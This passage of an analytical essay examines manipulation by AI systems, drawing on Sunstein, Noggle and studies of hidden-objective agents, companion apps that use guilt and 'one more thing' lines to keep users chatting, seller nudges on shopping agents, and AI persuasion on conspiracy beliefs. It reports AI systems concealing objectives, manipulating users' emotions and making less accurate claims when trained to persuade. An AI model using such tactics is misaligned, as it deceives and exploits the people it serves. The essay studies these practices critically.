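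In the emotional scenarios, people moved toward a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second agent and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rates were 61.4%, 59.6% and 28.3% according to the results section. The abstract reports 62.3% for the second agent and 35.8% for the helpful one, but the gap is large in both. The third agent's list of tactics made no significant difference, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to get the effect.

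These figures measure changed choices, not whether the agents bypassed anyone's reasoning. A participant who believed an agent's praise for a bad product may have reasoned well from what it told them. That would still be manipulation on the trickery account and on Sunstein's, because the agent concealed something the person needed to weigh. The trial also had no agent that argued for the harmful option while admitting its objective. Including one would help show how much of the effect came from concealment and how much from persuasive talk.

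The trial gives some evidence about whether the agents' influence was hidden. Without being asked, 13.2% of participants in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the second agent, and 28.9% did so for the third. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. More people may have noticed without saying so, and these figures are best read as minimums. Most participants in every group still called their agent helpful.

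Commercial apps already use something close to reply (c). Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how AI companions respond when users say goodbye, in research that the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) summarises. They had a language model play a user who chatted briefly with each app and then said goodbye. Across five popular apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used a manipulative tactic, such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 59%, depending on the app. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, used no such tactics in 200 replies.

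The team then tested some of these replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the companion replied with a neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When it said it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it begged them not to leave, saying it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

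Most people who stayed longer still meant to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had answered the manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving, which counted as engagement. The extra messages came from curiosity and anger, and the team found no sign that enjoyment or guilt produced them. So guilt, which would make reply (c) manipulative on Noggle's account, did not explain the effect here, though it might after months with the same companion.

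Curiosity is a harder case for a bypass test. If someone says they have one more thing to tell you, you have a reason to wait, so waiting doesn't show that they bypassed your judgment. But if the companion has nothing to tell you and uses the line only to keep you there, your curiosity rests on a false belief. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. This supports the hidden-influence account's idea that people can better defend themselves against influence they can see.

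### When the user's agent is the one nudged

People now also use AI agents to shop and choose for them, and sellers can nudge the agent instead of the person. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) uses an adapted game in which players pay to uncover the values of hidden prizes before choosing a basket. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people accepted a preselected basket about 88% of the time, while several of the 14 models accepted it 99 to 100% of the time. When the game highlighted misleading information, people used it 57% of the time, and most models used it 83 to 100% of the time.

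Newer models that reason at length sometimes came closer to the human rates, though they used much more computation. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents that reasoned more were less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to social influence.

The accounts of manipulation have trouble with this case because the seller influences the agent, but the user bears the loss. A seller's default may lead the agent to buy the wrong thing without affecting any of the user's beliefs or emotions. That would count as maneuvering in Noggle's 1996 paper. Sunstein's test concerns the chooser's deliberation, and the user did not deliberate about this purchase. The hidden-influence account may fit best, at least if the seller designed the page to exploit the agent, since the user could not easily know what had shaped a choice made on their behalf.

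### Bypass tests in written rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is a bypass test with a harm requirement added. The ban covers systems that have this distorting effect as well as those intended to have it, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines extend it to systems that learned manipulative techniques in training. The law therefore avoids much of the intent problem. It would probably not cover the invented chatbot, because an unwanted $20 charge is hardly significant harm.

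AI developers' own rules can cover smaller cases. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in January 2026, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise "bypass someone's rational agency". Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's standard that emotions should fit the facts. This second rule is more helpful in the cancellation case, because it forbids the feigned sadness and permits an accurate mention of the saved conversations. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec bar its models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda, and count psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as steering. The wording doesn't make clear what should happen when the agenda belongs to a company that wants to keep its subscribers.

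In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but he worries that a general legal right would be too vague and too broad. He would begin by banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms, one at a time. A legislature following this approach could limit a company to one "Are you sure?" prompt per cancellation without requiring a court to decide whether nagging bypasses anyone's reason.

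## Deciding whether an AI may nudge people toward health or truth

Rules against manipulation mostly aim at companies that profit when their users choose badly. An AI that gets people to stop smoking, or to give up a false belief, is harder to judge because those people may end up better off. Sunstein's test can show that the AI is manipulating them, but he needs something else to decide whether that is acceptable.

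### Sunstein's four cells

Sunstein sorts influences by how manipulative they are and by whether the influencer is both well-meaning and well-informed.

| | Well-meaning and informed | Ill-meaning or uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Not highly manipulative | Acceptable on welfare grounds, and perhaps on grounds of autonomy and dignity too | Unacceptable |
| Highly manipulative | Acceptable on welfare grounds, but objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity | Highly unacceptable |

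A health app that pushes every user to walk 10,000 steps a day, including one with a broken foot, belongs in the right-hand column, because good intentions alone don't put an influencer in the left. The hardest cases are in the lower-left cell, where the influence helps people without respecting them. The table doesn't show whether help or respect should take priority there, though Sunstein thinks the number of lives at stake is enough to justify graphic cigarette warnings.

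An influencer might also try to justify manipulation by appealing to consent, openness or majority approval. Sunstein thinks only consent is enough by itself. In his example, an alcoholic asks his wife to help him quit using any technique she can think of, including manipulation. If she manipulates him, she is respecting his decision. Consent can also be implicit, but then the influencer has to guess whether the person consents. When that guess could easily be wrong, Sunstein suggests asking outright.

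Sunstein thinks manipulation should usually be open, but that openness doesn't make it acceptable. He allows hidden manipulation in some cases, such as police dealing with a kidnapper, and perhaps when nothing else would save someone from a deadly addiction. A majority can't waive an individual's objection to being manipulated. Sunstein gives public approval some weight when the manipulation is mild, as in a vivid campaign against texting while driving. But if a company polls its users and most want a push toward exercise, it still doesn't have permission from the rest.

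### When the influencer knows more than the chooser

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons to think manipulation is wrong. The Kantian reason is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The welfarist reason, which concerns only how well people's lives go, comes from John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. People usually know more about their own tastes and circumstances than outsiders do, so a manipulator who displaces their judgment will often leave them worse off. There is also reason to suspect the manipulator's motives, since someone who really cared about the chooser could have tried persuasion.

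In the 2015 draft, Sunstein imagines a manipulator who is benign, knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes. A welfarist should celebrate this person, except for some welfare lost when people discover the manipulation and hate it. Sunstein answers that real manipulators are rarely like that. But an AI with years of someone's medical, sleep and spending records might come closer than any official could. It might know that a user who plans to smoke one cigarette always smokes five. The welfarist objection weakens as a well-meaning AI learns more, so the case against manipulation by that AI has to rest more on autonomy and dignity.

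The same knowledge also makes manipulation harder to excuse. Sunstein accepts that a well-meaning person may have no chance to persuade someone, because time is short or the other person is too ill to reason. An AI that can answer a smoker's questions at any hour will rarely have that excuse.

### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, is optimistic about what he calls choice engines. These are tools, often powered by AI, that use information about a person to recommend options that suit them. He begins with the weakness of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have less effect on people with self-control problems, who most need the help, than on everyone else. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same defect, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Such measures can improve the average diet while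 mostly changing diets that were already fine. A choice engine could focus on the people who need help.

The engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give the future too little weight. If a car costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 over ten years, the engine could list it first, show the calculation and leave every other car available. That would probably engage a buyer's reflection better than most car advertisements do, so it is hard to call manipulative under Sunstein's test.

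Stronger versions are more doubtful. A "moderately paternalistic" engine might make an employee click several times and answer "are you sure you want to?" before choosing a pension plan with high fees. Sunstein calls such obstacles "light patterns" because they help consumers, unlike "dark patterns", which harm them. Yet the invented chatbot in the cancellation example used much the same device to keep its subscriber. The better outcome may justify the obstacles, but it doesn't show that they work differently.

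Sunstein also names three risks. An engine may rely on a few crude facts such as age and income, it may have biases of its own, and its designers may use what it learns to exploit people. He asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and its suggestions included showing even more expensive cars first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) presents choice engines as a way to promote the freedom Mill and Hayek defended, because the engines can suit each person and still leave them the choice. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that he uses only half of Mill's argument. Mill also believed that people develop judgment by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who lets an engine guide every important decision for ten years still has all her options, but may no longer be able to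 assess them. The institute adds that an engine must decide which of her wishes to treat as biases, and that she may come to want whatever it recommends.

The point about biases is the stronger of the two and partly restores the welfarist objection. A smoker might say she would rather enjoy cigarettes than live to 90. An engine that corrects for present bias has to treat this preference either as a bias or as one of her values, and more data about her habits won't settle which it is.

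The evidence for the loss of judgment is weaker. The Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. This suggests that people learn less when software does their exercises. It is weaker evidence about buying cars, which most people do too rarely to get good at anyway. The loss could occur even if the engine explained its advice fully and honestly, so this is an objection to relying on AI, whether or not the AI manipulates anyone.

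### Two ways to help a smoker

The following two cases are invented. Ruth asks an AI assistant to help her stop smoking. Whenever she reports a craving, it shows her a photograph of her children and asks her to wait ten minutes. Owen uses an AI map app and has only ever asked it for directions. The app has inferred that he smokes, and it now sends him home along streets with no tobacconist. The route takes two minutes longer, and he can pick another.

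Ruth, unlike Owen, has consented. The photograph works on her feelings, but she asked for help, and her feelings about her children are relevant to whether she should smoke. Her consent to help with quitting doesn't extend to a false report that her lungs are failing.

Renzo's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, helps to explain those limits. He holds that people who manipulate you toward a goal you already have are still imposing an end of their own, which is that you reach it. They don't leave you free to decide whether or how to pursue it. Ruth made both decisions herself, provided the assistant told her what methods it would use, but Owen made neither. He may well wish he could quit, but the app has at most inferred this from his searches, and it could ask him.

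Consent becomes more difficult if Ruth tells the assistant at ten at night to leave her alone, because it must then choose between obeying her and protecting the decision she made that morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. One explanation is that he briefly undermines her autonomy to protect it in the long run.

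That defence depends on a real earlier decision, so it does not apply to Owen's app. Ruth's assistant could avoid Irving's problem by asking her in advance what to do when she wants to give in. If she says "ask me once more, then stop", it can follow her instruction. Without an instruction, it has no good way to tell a craving from a change of mind, so it should stop when she tells it to.

Disclosure matters more to Owen, because Ruth can already see what her assistant is doing. Suppose his app said, "This route avoids the shop where you buy cigarettes and takes two minutes longer." He could weigh the detour, and might reasonably ask where the app got the information that he smoked.

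A nudge might stop working once people know about it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested something close to this by warning some participants that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale among people who were warned and by 10.9 among those who weren't. The difference could easily be chance, but the experiment could have missed a real difference smaller than about 6 or 7 points.

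The result is encouraging, but this AI was giving people evidence, and evidence is just as good when you know why someone is offering it. Owen's detour may work partly because it keeps him from thinking about cigarettes, and the message would remind him of them. So the experiment doesn't show that a nudge like his would still work if it were disclosed.

Ruth can easily refuse by closing the app. Owen can reject the route just as easily, but he has no reason to while he doesn't know its purpose. Even with the message, he would have to refuse every evening unless he could switch the feature off permanently. If he gave in only because he was tired of refusing, the nudge would have become nagging. The app could avoid most of these problems by asking him once whether he would like help to quit.

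### Can the hidden detour be defended?

Owen's app had to suggest some route, but it didn't have to choose one for its effect on his smoking. A defender might argue that some framing is unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse the app's choice, just as a crowded subway train doesn't excuse the man who bumps his rival off it. The argument works better for a surgeon, who has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first even when giving both. But an AI that studies which order will sway a particular patient, and then uses it, does something it could have avoided.

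The philosopher Sarah Buss offers a different defence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she denies that manipulation takes away a person's autonomy, because the manipulator usually needs the target to make a choice. Owen, for example, still chooses his route. Buss also thinks autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since romantic love often involves a good deal of it.

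The encyclopedia suggests in reply that false beliefs and pressure make people less able to achieve their chosen ends, which is in some sense a loss of autonomy. That is a good objection to an assistant that lies to smokers. It is a weaker objection to the detour if Owen wants to quit, because the detour helps him do so. Renzo's objection still applies, since Owen had no say in how he would quit. If autonomous people would welcome some manipulation, as Buss thinks, an assistant has good reason to ask them whether they do.

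The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects that nudges threaten dignity, meaning people's sense of their own worth as choosers. Reviewing Sunstein's work in The New York Review of Books in 2014, he argued that a nudge leaves people's bad habits of choice in place and arranges things so that those habits produce a good result. Owen would still buy cigarettes whenever he passed a tobacconist. Sunstein asks in reply what is insulting about automatic enrolment in a savings plan that people can freely leave. Waldron concedes that each strategy seems sensible on its own, but he is less sure that he wants to live in "nudge-world", where someone has arranged almost every choice. An assistant that plans a person's meals, routes and reading could bring us closer to that world than a government could by redesigning forms and cafeterias.

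Waldron would prefer to become a better chooser, and an AI could help because it can explain things. It could show Owen that he buys cigarettes only on days he walks past the shop, then let him choose his own route home.

An AI could also give Owen figures that officials leave out. Waldron notes that 15 to 20% of 60-year-old men who have smoked a pack a day for 40 years will die of lung cancer. He thinks officials prefer to say that smoking raises the risk, because some smokers would take comfort in the 80 to 85% chance of not dying of the disease. An AI could give Owen the percentage and discuss whether it is any comfort.

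### Changing minds with evidence

An AI can correct a false belief by giving evidence against it, or by other means such as shame or repetition. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. But people might have changed their minds because the machine seemed neutral or the conversation was patient and friendly, rather than because of the evidence.

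The 2026 paper by Costello and colleagues reports two experiments, with 2,193 American adults in all, that removed the possible causes one at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI and rated it again. These are some of the results from the first experiment:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
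|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Researchers tell the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the standard one. In it, the AI still said that the theory was false, but instead of facts it used stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. Removing the facts also removed the sources and precise details, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so most of the effect didn't depend on a long, friendly exchange.

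Costello and colleagues also cite 2025 studies that support their explanation. In one, people who believed they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much as people who knew they were talking to an AI. In another, AI canvassers in the Canadian and Polish elections became much less persuasive when researchers kept them from making factual claims. In these settings, at least, a developer can respect people's reasoning and still change their minds.

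However, the claims that persuade people may not be true. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked by getting the models to use more information, but where they increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

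If a company trains an AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories and measures only how far belief falls, it may therefore be training the AI to make things up. The company also has to check whether what the AI tells people is true.

### True beliefs held for bad reasons

Suppose someone thinks the Moon landing was fake because the flag seems to wave in the wind. An AI could explain that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out, invent a confession by the person who started the rumour, or say that intelligent people find the theory embarrassing. If all three reduced the person's belief in the theory by the same amount, a researcher who looked only at belief ratings would count them as equally successful.

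The invented confession replaces one false belief with another. The remark about intelligent people is no evidence about the Moon. Some conspiracies are real, and the same remark could just as easily turn someone against a true theory. The person would also have no answer for the next friend who mentioned the flag. Sunstein's test can count the remark as manipulative because it gives the person nothing relevant to think about. The resulting belief is true, so on Noggle's 1996 account the fault would have to lie in the undeserved embarrassment.

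In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that autonomy requires people to act for genuine reasons that fit their own commitments, whether or not anyone intended to manipulate them. Graff argues that social media algorithms often lead people to act on things that aren't reasons. The account is about action, but it extends naturally to belief. For example, someone who gives up a false theory out of embarrassment has a more accurate opinion but no reason for it.

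Trust in a reliable source is a good reason to believe something, though. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer have never read the studies, and they are right to rely on doctors. In three experiments that Costello and colleagues analysed together, the conversations had more effect on people who trusted AI more, but still lowered belief by about 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. Taking an AI's word is as reasonable as taking a doctor's only if the AI is as reliable on the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings suggest that training an AI to persuade can make it less reliable.

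In an emergency, having a true belief may matter more than having a good reason for it. A diabetic who thinks insulin is part of a plot could die before any evidence persuades him. If an AI used an exaggerated story to frighten him into taking insulin, the AI would be manipulating him, and saving his life might justify that. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that accurate evidence would probably work better than fear when someone has time to think.
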